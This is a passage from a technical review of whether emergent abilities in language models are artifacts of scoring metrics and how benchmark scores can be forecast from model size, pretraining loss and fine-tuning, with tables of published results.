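Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the argument on the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI then offered publicly, which had 350 million to 175 billion parameters. They gave the models two-digit multiplications and four-digit additions, with two solved examples in each prompt. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped with model size, but performance improved much more smoothly when they scored the same outputs by token edit distance.

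They then generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as p^L implies. This second result is more useful for forecasting because it concerns accuracy itself rather than a substitute measure.

Four models are very few for judging whether a curve is smooth, especially with nothing between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. Berti and colleagues point out irregularities in the edit-distance curves. They also object that the accuracy plot for the larger test has a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from 10% to 100% looks modest. That rise is large, but the logarithmic axis also reveals that the small models were already improving, which a linear axis hides.

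For BIG-Bench as a whole, Schaeffer and colleagues reasoned that a real jump in ability should appear under any reasonable metric. They used a score from the BIG-Bench team that divides the total change across model sizes by the typical change from one size to the next:

emergence score = ± (highest − lowest) / √(median of the squared steps)

The sign is positive if the best result comes from a larger model than the worst. At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. In a separate list that Wei had labeled by hand, 4 metrics did, and two of them, multiple-choice accuracy and exact match, accounted for over 92% of the cases.

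The count of 5 depends on a strict cutoff. According to Berti and colleagues, a case needed an emergence score above 100, so the median step had to be less than 1% of the total change. They give the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The range is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the emergence score is only 8.5, despite the obvious jump from 20% to 90%.

The 92% figure does not depend on that cutoff, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics. If 90% of all results used them, about 90% of the jumps would occur with them even if the metric made no difference. Schaeffer and colleagues also ran a more direct test, which kept the tasks and models fixed. They took tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice accuracy jumped and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared.

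They also deliberately produced jumps in vision models, where they knew of no earlier reports of sudden abilities. As they enlarged small networks that compress and reconstruct images, the average error fell smoothly. When they instead counted the images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. They got a similar effect by requiring a network to classify several handwritten characters in a row without a mistake. These experiments prove that a metric can create a jump, but not that it created the ones in language models.

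One weakness of this approach is that someone who already knows where the jump is can look for a metric that removes it. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can choose a metric to create or remove a jump. But their choices were not arbitrary, because they derived which kinds of metric should give smooth curves, and the Brier score was already one of BIG-Bench's metrics.

### Errors that come together

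The formula p^L assumes that all tokens are equally hard and that errors are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues admit in a footnote that the independence assumption is false, but defend the formula as an approximation that reproduces the shape of the published curves.

Accuracy on whole answers can depend heavily on how errors cluster. If a model gets 90% of tokens right and its errors are independent, it gets 59% of five-token answers right. If it instead gets nine in ten answers entirely right and the tenth entirely wrong, its token accuracy and whole-answer accuracy are both 90%, which removes the gap between the two measures that the argument depends on.

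Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, found both kinds of error when they asked seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to add pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits. One common mistake was to carry wrongly in borderline columns, where the digits add up to exactly 9 or 10. These errors were largely independent, so the chance of avoiding them all was close to (1 − p)^n, where p is now the error rate per borderline column and n is the number of such columns. Only about a fifth of columns are borderline, so n is usually much smaller than the number of digits.

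The other common mistake was to misalign the two numbers before adding them, which can make almost every digit of the answer wrong. For most of the models, the distribution of edit distances therefore had two peaks, one for small errors and one for answers that were almost entirely wrong. If larger models stopped misaligning numbers over a narrow range of sizes, edit distance would improve suddenly as well.

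*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) reports that a formula with a constant, independent error rate fits poorly on repetitive tasks such as reversing a list. The paper's alternative assumes that small errors accumulate and cause a wrong token once they cross a threshold. It predicts accuracy near 100% on short tasks and fits most of the paper's data, though it failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) also rejects a uniform error rate and attributes most errors to a minority of key tokens.

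These results mean that p^L is a poor tool for calculating a particular model's accuracy from its average token loss. They do not refute the claim that accuracy can hide gradual improvement, because they all come from varying the length of the task for a given model, whereas the dispute over emergence concerns models of different sizes on the same task.

### Whether partial credit measures partial ability

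Berti and colleagues doubt that edit distance measures arithmetic skill. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724. If a model answers 2724, the error is only one token by their count, but the answer is off by 7,000. Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, argues more broadly that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and that any rule for rewarding 37 would be arbitrary.

Miranda answered this kind of objection in AIhub's interview *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024) by comparing partial credit to a school exam, where a student who forgets to carry a one still gets some marks. The comparison works for carrying errors, since the rest of the calculation may be sound, but less well for edit distance in general, which gives the same credit for any single wrong digit, whatever caused it.

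Partial credit does not always smooth the curve either. Wei and colleagues scored three BIG-Bench tasks with metrics that reward partly correct text, including BLEU and ROUGE, and the jumps remained. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that BLEU and the version of ROUGE they examined are sharp metrics too. BLEU can give a perfect three-word answer a score of zero because the answer contains no four-word sequence to match. This weakens the evidence for real jumps, but it does not explain the kinks in cross-entropy, such as the large one Wei points to on a task of converting phonetic transcriptions into ordinary spelling.

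### From a smoother curve to a forecast

A smooth substitute metric helps a forecaster only if it can be converted back into the score they want to predict. Wei wrote in his reply that he had seen no substantial evidence of anyone doing this for exact match or multiple choice. He called it an open question whether one could predict a large model's cross-entropy from small models and then convert it into accuracy. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the abilities remain unpredictable in the sense that Schaeffer's team had not explained how to tell which metrics will show a jump, or when.

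The conversion is hardest for tasks with many steps. Barak, in *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), compares the problem to an athlete whose jumping height improves steadily while the chance of clearing a one-meter hurdle rises sharply. Anyone who knows the hurdle's height can forecast success from the athlete's progress. Barak argues that for many real tasks, nobody knows beforehand which simpler skills they combine, so there is no equivalent of jumping height to measure.

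Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, also object to substitute metrics and instead measure the original score more finely. Their method, PassUntil, randomly samples a model's answers to the same question until it has succeeded r times, usually once or twice. If this takes K attempts, the estimated pass rate is r/K. With up to 100,000 attempts per question, they could detect pass rates of around 1 in 100,000, which an ordinary test would record as zero. When r is 1, the estimate is biased upward, averaging nearly 7 in 1,000 for a true pass rate of 1 in 1,000.

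They derived a law for the pass rate with the same form as the accuracy formula above:

pass rate = exp(−c × N^(−α))

Taking logarithms twice turns this into a straight line against log N, which is easy to extrapolate. They fitted it to models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and forecast the pass rates of a model with 2.4 billion. Fitting each question separately usually gave better results than fitting the whole test. They handled hard questions that the small models almost never passed by first predicting the loss on the correct answer, then converting it into a pass rate using the relation found on easier questions. This was an early version of the two-step forecast that Wei had asked for.

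| Task and training data | Forecast, question by question | Actual pass rate | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (writing code), code only | 5.987% | 5.990% | −0.05% |
| HumanEval, code and general text | 4.402% | 4.279% | +2.9% |
| Date Understanding, code and general text | 0.352% | 0.346% | +1.7% |
| Emoji Movie (naming films from emojis), code and general text | 0.3112% | 0.2608% | +19% |

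Hu and colleagues put the first result in their abstract, but the other three give a better idea of what to expect. They also extrapolated only a short way, to a model with 1.6 times as many parameters as the largest in the fit. Because they trained each model on text in proportion to its size, the larger model took about 2.6 times as much compute. The method does not work for multiple choice, where lucky guesses hide small improvements.

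Some abilities did not follow the law even when measured at this resolution. On five of eight BIG-Bench tasks in which the model had to pick up an unusual pattern from examples, the pass rate grew increasingly faster than the formula predicted. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts, so the shape of the curve remained unclear.

Having to get many steps right cannot explain this acceleration. Hu and colleagues prove that if every step follows the law at its own speed, progress on the whole task slows down relative to the law, because the easy steps improve first and the slowest one then limits progress. They suggest that a model may have several internal mechanisms for one task, and that a faster-improving one takes over as models grow. A curve that assumes two such mechanisms fits the data better, but they call their test superficial. If they are right,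 a forecaster could fit the small models perfectly and still underestimate a large one.

Schaeffer has made this argument with varying confidence. He told Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric, while the paper says that language models may still have emergent abilities. In a later interview, Imbue's *Rylan Schaeffer, Stanford* (2024), he said the jury was "definitely still out." The more cautious version has held up better. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the metric explains some reported jumps but not all of them. Some persist under continuous measures such as the Brier score, and *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) traces others to differences between repeated training runs.

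## A loss threshold on MMLU: the Zhipu and Tsinghua experiments

Researchers usually plot emergent abilities against model size or compute. Plotting them against pretraining loss puts a small model trained for a long time and a large model trained briefly on the same scale. Wei and colleagues had already plotted MMLU accuracy against perplexity on Wikipedia text, but the gap in size among the Gopher and Chinchilla models kept the plot from showing where accuracy rises above chance.

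Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) filled that gap with their own models in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. The team works at Zhipu AI, a Chinese AI company, and Tsinghua University in Beijing.

### Thirty-one models on one corpus

All the models used the same tokenizer, nearly the same architecture as Meta's LLaMA, and the same training text, which was four parts English to one part Chinese. Loss values are comparable only if all three stay fixed.

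In the first experiment, Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens, or roughly 60 to 70 per model. In the second, they trained 28 smaller models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens and ran each one to completion. The completed runs avoid a problem with checkpoints. Developers lower the learning rate during a run, so a checkpoint from the middle is usually somewhat worse than a model whose whole schedule was planned for that number of tokens.

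They tested the models on six kinds of task, each in English and Chinese. The table gives the correlations between score and loss for the three large runs. The rank correlation is −1 if every drop in loss comes with a higher score, and the linear correlation is −1 if the points lie on a downward-sloping straight line.

| Kind of task | English set | Rank | Linear | Chinese set | Rank | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
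| Factual questions without options | TriviaQA | −0.996 | −0.994 | NLPCC-KBQA | −0.984 | −0.982 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation | HellaSwag | −0.996 | −0.994 | ClozeT | −0.986 | −0.985 |
| Questions about a given text | RACE | −0.977 | −0.963 | C3 | −0.988 | −0.993 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | WinoGrande | −0.978 | −0.988 | CLUEWSC | −0.947 | −0.972 |
| Exam questions | MMLU | −0.804 | −0.903 | C-Eval | −0.831 | −0.884 |
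| Math word problems | GSM8K | −0.975 | −0.874 | GSM8K-Chinese | −0.948 | −0.829 |

When Du and colleagues plotted scores against pretraining loss, the points for the three model sizes fell on one curve on every task. At a loss of about 2.0, for example, the models' TriviaQA scores were indistinguishable. When the same scores were plotted against compute, the curves separated on most tasks. The points for the 28 smaller models also largely fell on common curves when plotted against loss.

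This result is a description rather than a prediction by the standard set out earlier, because the team did not fit a curve to small models and test it on the 32-billion-parameter one. It does suggest a way to forecast, because if equal loss means equal scores, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's checkpoints show how the largest model will score at each loss down to the small model's final loss. They give no information about scores at lower losses. By the 6ND shortcut, the small model took about 2.7 × 10²² operations to train and the largest about 4.8 × 10²³, or 18 times as many.

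Du and colleagues also looked for the pattern in other people's models. For LLaMA, they took losses and scores on six tasks from the published plots. Most points for the four model sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, lay on one trend. But at losses above 1.8, which covers roughly the first 10% of its training tokens, the 65-billion-parameter model scored worse than smaller models with the same loss. Du and colleagues suspect that Meta smoothed the curves, which would distort the early points most, but they had no intermediate checkpoints to check this. The points for Pythia, a family of open models with public checkpoints, fell on one curve for all six tasks they examined.

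### Four tasks that stay at chance until a loss of 2.2

On eight of the twelve tasks, scores improved smoothly from the start. On the other four (MMLU, C-Eval and the two GSM8K sets), all three large models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved gradually. Even the 1.5-billion-parameter model crossed this threshold, so the ability did not require a larger one. The 28 smaller models all stayed close to chance on these four tasks. Three BIG-Bench tasks from Wei and colleagues' list also had a clear turning point.

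The LLaMA and Pythia data cannot confirm the threshold. Even the largest Pythia model is at chance on MMLU and GSM8K, and Meta did not publish LLaMA's training curves for either benchmark.

The rank correlations for MMLU and C-Eval are weak. A long stretch of random scores would explain this, because it scrambles the ranking of checkpoints. GSM8K is in the same group of four, but its rank correlation is −0.975, about as strong as RACE's, so its scores probably rose slowly even where the curve looks flat.

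### The same threshold under continuous metrics

If accuracy on MMLU jumps only because each answer is scored 0 or 1, a continuous metric should remove the jump. Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval by choice probability and by Brier score. Choice probability stayed at chance until the loss reached the same threshold at which accuracy jumps. The Brier score improved earlier, but they argue that this does not indicate skill.

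Their argument rests on the score of a model that ignores the question. Suppose that it always gives the options A to D the same four probabilities, p(A) to p(D). On a question whose answer is A, its Brier score is

(1 − p(A))² + p(B)² + p(C)² + p(D)² = 1 − 2p(A) + S

where S is the sum of the four squared probabilities. In MMLU and C-Eval, each letter is the correct answer about equally often. Averaged over such questions, the term 2p(A) becomes 2 × 1/4, because the four probabilities sum to one, and

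average Brier score = 0.5 + S

S is smallest when all four probabilities are 0.25, which gives S = 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25 and a Brier score of 0.75. A model that always puts all its probability on A has S = 1 and a score of 1.5. If that model spreads its probability more evenly during training, its score falls toward 0.75 even if it has learned nothing about any question. Only a score below 0.75 requires the model to connect questions with answers. Choice probability does not have this problem, because a model that ignores the question averages exactly 25% however it divides its probability.

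Du and colleagues make the same objection to the Brier-score test by Schaeffer and colleagues, in which the jumps of Google's LaMDA models disappeared. Some scores in that test are so low that Du and colleagues assume Schaeffer's team divided them by the number of options. The chance score would then be 0.25 for two options, 0.1875 for four and 0.16 for five, and only the largest model would have done better than chance on the four tasks. The smooth curves would mostly show small models becoming less confident in wrong answers. The division is a guess, but the objection is sound for any Brier curve that is worse than chance.

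They object to the loss on correct answers for a similar reason, since the loss on the wrong answers can fall equally fast.

### Emergence as a function of loss

From these results, Du and colleagues derive a new definition. An ability is emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower pretraining loss have it. With scores rescaled so that chance is 0, they write

score(L) = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

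where L is the pretraining loss, η is the loss threshold and f rises as L falls. The older definition by model size follows from this one. If the amount of training text is fixed, loss depends on the number of parameters N as

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

and a model exceeds chance once N passes N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α). Here L∞ is the loss that an infinitely large model would have on that amount of text, and N₀ and α are fitted constants.

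In this conversion, a small error in η produces a large error in the forecast model size. Suppose a forecaster places the threshold 0.3 nats above L∞ when it is really 0.2 nats above. With the Hoffmann exponent of 0.34, the model must be (0.3/0.2)^(1/0.34), or about 3.3 times, as large as forecast.

The definition also gives no way to find η in advance, since the score is 0 at every loss above η. Du and colleagues draw this conclusion and add that there may be no further thresholds at lower losses.

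### Learning to answer with letters

The threshold on MMLU could be the point at which a model learns to match letters to options. Before that point, accuracy when answering by letter and the probability assigned to the correct choice both stay near 25%, so continuous metrics cannot rule out this explanation.

Whether it applies depends on how Du and colleagues scored the options, which they do not report. Their evaluation appendix lists only the data splits and the number of examples. They seem to have used letter form, because their discussion of the Brier score treats the options as the labels A to D and their small models scored what one would expect in that format.

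In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten models that differed only in random seed, each with 7 billion parameters, on 210 billion tokens. On MMLU, the models averaged 25.9% in letter form and 37.5% in cloze form. The largest of Du and colleagues' 28 smaller models had 6 billion parameters and up to 250 billion training tokens, and still scored near chance. A model of that kind should have scored well above chance in cloze form.

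Gu and colleagues found the same split in models from several developers. The table gives a selection of their MMLU scores.

| Model | Letter form | Cloze form |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 26.5% | 31.1% |
| Pythia-6.7B | 25.4% | 37.7% |
| Falcon-7B | 28.0% | 42.1% |
| OLMo-7B | 28.3% | 40.5% |
| OLMo-7B-0424 | 54.4% | 42.4% |
| Llama3-8B | 66.6% | 51.1% |
| Llama3-70B | 79.8% | 60.7% |

From Pythia-1B to Pythia-6.7B, the cloze score rises by more than 6 points while the letter score stays at chance. From OLMo-7B to its later version OLMo-7B-0424, the cloze score rises by only 2 points, but the letter score nearly doubles. Gu and colleagues also tracked OLMo-7B-0424 during training. Its letter score stayed at chance for about 400 billion tokens while its cloze score improved. Then the letter score rose sharply and the cloze score leveled off.

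Madaan and colleagues saw a similar jump when they trained a model with 13 billion parameters. At around 800 billion tokens, its accuracy on letter-form MMLU and the probability it assigned to the correct answer both rose suddenly. Schaeffer and Koyejo, who had earlier argued that metrics create many such jumps, co-wrote the paper.

Du and colleagues attribute the difference between their two groups of tasks to difficulty. They point out that RACE, on which performance improved from the start, had a prompt similar to MMLU's, with exam questions and solved examples, but asks only about a text included in the prompt. If they scored RACE by letters, this is good evidence against the letter explanation, because their small models could evidently use letters. But a similar prompt does not show how they scored the answers, and GPT-3's developers had scored RACE in cloze form.

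Gu and colleagues' data make difficulty a weak explanation for chance-level scores in letter form. Pythia-6.7B scored 72.6% on ARC-Easy and 62.1% on CommonsenseQA in cloze form, but only 24.9% and 20.5% in letter form, both at chance. A model at this stage scores at chance on easy questions as well as hard ones when it has to answer with a letter, and this is probably true of RACE too.

The letter explanation is therefore likely for MMLU and C-Eval, though only the team's evaluation code could confirm it. The threshold is still real, since the team's models did begin to score above chance at a loss of about 2.2. But they probably gained the ability to use the format at that point, and already had much of the knowledge.

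Learning the format may not be a single step, either. A model that has learned to answer by letter may still have to learn to do so for many individual facts. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) followed 230 simple facts, such as the capital of France, through 105 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model. It tested each fact in six formats, including sentence completion and multiple choice. Once the model could handle a format and knew a fact in another format, it should have been able to give that fact in both. In 47.9% of the testable cases, it could not do so by the expected checkpoint.

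Forecasters can get a usable signal from small models by scoring them in cloze form, as Qian and colleagues also found, but they cannot use it to predict when the letter score will start to rise sharply. Falcon-7B and OLMo-7B-0424 have almost the same cloze score, but their letter scores differ by 26 points. Training text that contains many multiple-choice questions could produce such a gap. Because of this possibility, *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) uses cloze form for MMLU when it relates benchmark scores to how well models compress text, which is another way to measure loss. In the usual letter form, the scores of the Chinese model families Yi and Qwen changed by nearly 20 points on average and no longer fitted the linear trend, a possible sign of overfitting to multiple-choice tests.

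Forecasters usually still have to predict the letter score. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on a later generation of OLMo models, gives MMLU scores only in letter form, because all the models it compares score much higher that way.

### Math word problems have no letters

GSM8K consists of grade-school math word problems. The model is given a few worked solutions, then writes out its reasoning and a numerical answer, so multiple-choice letters cannot explain a threshold there. Du and colleagues suggest, without testing the idea, that a model may master one pattern in its training text, such as addition, while it still predicts the text as a whole poorly. They compare this to grokking, in which a small network suddenly generalizes long after it has memorized its training examples.

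The metric could be a more ordinary explanation for the GSM8K result, since a model must get several steps right to reach the correct answer, as in the arithmetic tests on GPT-3. Du and colleagues used continuous metrics only on MMLU and C-Eval, so they did not rule out this explanation for GSM8K.

The ten models that Madaan and colleagues trained are consistent with GSM8K accuracy rising gradually at first. They averaged 4.1% on GSM8K after 210 billion tokens. On a scale where 1 means that a score never falls from one checkpoint to the next, GSM8K accuracy rated 0.74 and accuracy on MMLU with lettered answers rated 0.09. The models were improving at word problems while their MMLU scores only fluctuated. Loss on the correct GSM8K solutions, the most obvious continuous substitute for accuracy, rated only 0.30, so it followed training less reliably than accuracy did.

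None of this explains why exam questions and word problems share a threshold. MMLU and C-Eval could share one because they need the same letter skill, and the two GSM8K sets because one is a translation of the other. It may be a coincidence that accuracy on both pairs begins to improve at a loss of about 2.2. In another family of models, the two thresholds differ.

### Why 2.2 applies only to these models

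Pretraining loss is an average per token, so it depends on the tokenizer. A loss of 2.2 nats on tokens that average four bytes is 0.79 bits per byte. If another tokenizer produced tokens 10% longer, a model that predicted the text equally well would have a loss of 2.42 nats. The text matters as much, because some text is easier to predict. Du and colleagues warn that losses from different training datasets are not directly comparable, and propose measuring all models on one public text collection, with a correction for vocabulary size.

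In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) show how much the loss threshold can vary. They measured it in two versions of OpenLLaMA (an open family modeled on LLaMA) that were trained on different text.

| Task and version | Text on which they measured loss | Threshold, nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, version 1 | its training text | 1.98 |
| MMLU, version 1 | its training text | 1.81 |
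| MMLU, version 1 | C4 | 2.23 |
| MMLU, version 2 | C4 | 2.32 |

Version 1's loss threshold on MMLU is 1.81 or 2.23, depending only on which text is used to measure the loss. The second value is close to Du and colleagues' 2.2, but the similarity means little because the two losses were measured on different text with different tokenizers.

Version 2 began to score above chance at a higher loss than version 1, which Snell and colleagues take as a sign that version 2's training data were better. But the two versions also have different tokenizers. The thresholds differ by 4%, and the tokenizers would explain all of that if version 2's tokens were 4% longer on C4. Measuring loss in bits per byte would have shown whether any difference remained.

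Even when measured on the same text, loss is a poor predictor of benchmark scores across models with very different training histories. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 reasoning models from six families by their loss on general web text, and the average rank correlation with benchmark scores was only 0.36. Those models had been trained further after pretraining, which can change loss on ordinary text, so the correlation is probably lower than it would be for base models.

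### Moving the threshold by fine-tuning

Models with a loss above the threshold all score at chance, but Snell and colleagues got information from them by fine-tuning them, that is, training them further on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models began to score above chance at a higher loss than models that only saw a few examples in the prompt, and more fine-tuning data raised the threshold further.

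The forecast works backward from this shift. First they describe the score as a flat line that bends upward at a threshold E:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

B is the score at chance and A the slope after the bend. Then they fine-tune checkpoints of a small model on varying numbers of examples D and fit the movement of the threshold:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

The constants k, α and C come from the fit. Reducing D to the few examples in an ordinary prompt then gives the threshold without fine-tuning.

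They fitted the curves on checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model and tested the forecasts on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The last column shows how much more compute went into the first model to score above chance than into the largest model needed for a successful forecast. CoLA tests the ability to judge whether sentences are grammatical.

| Task | Forecast threshold | Measured threshold | Lead in compute |
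|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.814 | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.984 | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.833 | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.827 | 1.9 times |

The forecasts in the table are close, but the leads depend on a generous rule that counts an error of up to 0.1 nats as a success. In Meta's Llama 2 family, the 34-billion-parameter model has a loss 0.1 nats lower than the 13-billion-parameter model and took 2.6 times the compute to train. If the OpenLLaMA models scale similarly, the permitted error is larger than the lead on two of the four tasks.

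The method is also fragile. On MMLU, leaving out the two largest fine-tuning sets raised the error from 0.04 to 1.02 nats. On CommonsenseQA, leaving out only the last checkpoint raised it from 0.003 to 0.99. A forecaster who did not yet have the larger models would have struggled to tell a good fit from a bad one.

Snell and colleagues do not know why fine-tuning moves the threshold. On MMLU, fine-tuning with a rank-1 LoRA adapter, which makes the lowest-rank change possible to each weight matrix, moved it about as far as full fine-tuning. The threshold barely moved when they trained an artificial prefix for the prompt and kept the model's weights fixed, or when they increased the number of solved examples in the prompt from zero to five.

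Such a small update seems more likely to teach a format than the content of 57 subjects, which fits the letter explanation. But the weakest checkpoints stayed near chance even after fine-tuning on the full set of questions, so practice with the format was not enough. Snell and colleagues also found that the thresholds on MMLU and CommonsenseQA remained when they replaced accuracy with a continuous measure based on log-probabilities.

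They also tried a real forecast, on the difficult programming problems of the APPS benchmark. The Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters solved at most 0.16% of them. The method placed the threshold about 0.15 nats below the loss of the 70-billion-parameter model. Reaching that loss would take a Llama 2 model with about 325 billion parameters (likely range 250 to 500 billion). No Llama 2 model is that large, so nobody can check the forecast. Even if it is right, it gives only the point at which scores rise above zero, not how fast they rise afterward.

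## Twelve multiple-choice benchmarks: how wrong answers make accuracy harder to predict

Du and colleagues had objected to task loss because the loss on the wrong answers can fall just as fast. Schaeffer and colleagues focused on wrong answers in their 2025 paper on why benchmark scores are hard to forecast, published at the machine-learning conference ICML. Three of them had called emergent abilities a mirage in an earlier paper. In the 2025 paper, the team looked for the step in the scoring where the link between compute and performance weakens.

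### One correlation for every question

The researchers tested public models from five families on twelve benchmarks, including ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU and PIQA, using the default settings of the Language Model Evaluation Harness. Some series consist of models of different sizes, and others consist of checkpoints from one model's training.

| Series | What varies | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14 million to 12 billion parameters | 9 |
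| Pythia-12B | 2 million to 300 billion training tokens | 8 |
| Cerebras-GPT | 111 million to 13 billion parameters, with about 20 tokens per parameter | 7 |
| OLMo-7B | 4 billion to 2.4 trillion training tokens | 7 |
| INCITE-7B | 240 billion to 1 trillion training tokens | 6 |
| Amber, from LLM360 | 0 to 1.26 trillion training tokens | 13 |

For each question, Schaeffer and colleagues calculated the correlation between the models' compute and their scores, whereas most work on forecasting starts from a benchmark's average score. They then compared how these correlations were distributed under different metrics.

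Each correlation is based on only 6 to 13 data points. With seven points, a rank correlation exceeds 0.75 by chance about 2% of the time, so chance is unlikely to explain why most questions exceed that value. The INCITE series provides the weakest evidence because its compute varies only about fourfold. Its results also differed somewhat from the others, and the researchers suspect its training data contained benchmark questions.

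### From log-likelihood to accuracy

Scoring starts with the log-likelihood of the correct answer, summed over its tokens without length correction. The table shows how the later steps transform it, with results for ARC Challenge.

| Quantity | What the step discards | Questions with a rank correlation above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood of the correct answer | (starting point) | about 90% |
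| Probability of the correct answer | the spacing between models, but not their order | about 90% |
| Choice probability | any gain that the correct answer shares with the wrong ones | about 40% |
| Brier score | very little | about 40% |
| Accuracy | everything except whether the correct answer ranks first | lower still |

The first step only converts log-likelihoods back into probabilities. Suppose four models, evenly spaced in compute, have log-likelihoods of −8, −6, −4 and −2. Their probabilities are 0.03%, 0.25%, 1.8% and 13.5%. These no longer lie on a straight line, so the linear correlation with compute falls from 1 to 0.84. The rank correlation stays at 1 because the order of the models does not change.

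Rescaling probabilities to the listed options does the most to make accuracy harder to predict. In the photosynthesis example, the correct answer had a log-likelihood of −12 and "sunlight" had −8. If a larger model raises the log-likelihood of all four options by 2 nats, each becomes about seven times as likely and the task loss falls from 0.72 to 0.60 bits per byte, but the choice probability of the correct answer stays at 1.8% and the model still picks "sunlight".

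Real models behave somewhat like this. Schaeffer and colleagues found that probability tends to rise with compute on both correct and incorrect options. One likely reason is that test writers choose plausible wrong answers, so a model that gets better at predicting text about plants assigns higher probability to all four options. Rescaling removes this shared gain and leaves only the difference between the correct answer and the wrong ones, which changes less regularly. Among questions with the same probability on the correct answer, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

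Accuracy then depends on how the probability on the wrong options is divided among them. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of a question with four options and a probability of 0.4 on the correct one.

| | Rest spread evenly | Rest on one rival |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Probabilities of the wrong answers | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.6, 0, 0 |
| Loss on the correct answer, nats | 0.92 | 0.92 |
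| Accuracy | 1 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.48 | 0.72 |

The example assumes that the four options share all of the model's probability, which is far from true in cloze form. An option with a log-likelihood of −12 has a probability of about 6 in a million. The point still holds, because accuracy depends only on which option ranks first.

On a four-option question, a choice probability above 0.5 guarantees a correct answer, and one below 0.25 guarantees a wrong answer. Between those values, the outcome depends on how the remaining probability is split among the wrong options, and many questions pass through this range as a model improves. Schaeffer and colleagues say that choice probability contains little information about accuracy anywhere below 0.5, which is a little too pessimistic for values below 0.25.

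The Brier score changes gradually with how probability is spread over the wrong answers, but it is calculated from probabilities rescaled over the answer choices, so it cannot recover the information lost in rescaling. This qualifies the mirage paper's result with the Brier score, because a metric can give a smoother curve without being much easier to predict from compute.

### How strong the evidence for this ordering is

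For every combination of benchmark, model series and summary statistic, Schaeffer and colleagues checked whether the correlations with compute weakened in the order that the chain implies. The order held in at least 82.4% of cases for linear (Pearson) correlation, and in 85.6% and 90.4% for Spearman and Kendall rank correlation.

These cases overlap a good deal. The four summary statistics were the mean correlation, the median correlation, the area under a curve showing the share of questions above each correlation value, and the distance from a perfect correlation. The area always equals the mean plus one, and the distance, as usually defined, equals one minus the mean whenever the mean is positive. Three of the four statistics are therefore nearly the same test. MMLU also has a large weight because the researchers analyzed its 57 subjects separately.

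The last step, to accuracy, also looks worse than it is, because accuracy on a single question can only be 0 or 1, which limits how strongly it can correlate with compute. If only the largest of seven models gets a question right, the rank correlation is 0.61, even though accuracy never falls as compute grows. If the largest three or four get it right, the correlation is 0.87. Choice probability is continuous, so this limit does not affect the drop from 90% to 40%, which is the more important result.

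The researchers acknowledge that they did not test predictions on held-out models, so none of these figures is a forecasting error. They identified where information about scale is lost, but did not measure how many percentage points this loss would add to the error in predicted accuracy.

### Whether the shifts cancel in an average

Forecasters mostly want the score on a whole benchmark. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that shifts among wrong answers do not "average out" across questions, because accuracy does not change in proportion to probability.

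Suppose a model answering a four-option question gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 and each wrong option 0.2. Moving 0.1 from one wrong option to another leaves its answer correct, but moving more than 0.2 onto one wrong option from the other two makes it incorrect. No shift among the wrong options can improve the result. If one wrong option instead has 0.6 and the others have 0, the model is already wrong, and such shifts can only help. The average probability on a wrong option is 0.2 in both cases, so it doesn't show which case applies. The argument is therefore right that a forecaster cannot calculate accuracy from average probabilities alone.

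Average accuracy can be steady even when results on individual questions are erratic, because independent fluctuations largely cancel. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and on 200 of them the correct answer scores so close to the strongest wrong answer that small fluctuations decide the result like a coin toss. If the tosses are independent, the number of correct answers among the 200 typically varies by about 7, or 0.7 points of accuracy. Shifts with a common cause can have a much larger effect. If a model developed a stronger preference for short answers, and this made it get all 200 questions right or all 200 wrong, accuracy would move 10 points from the coin-toss average.

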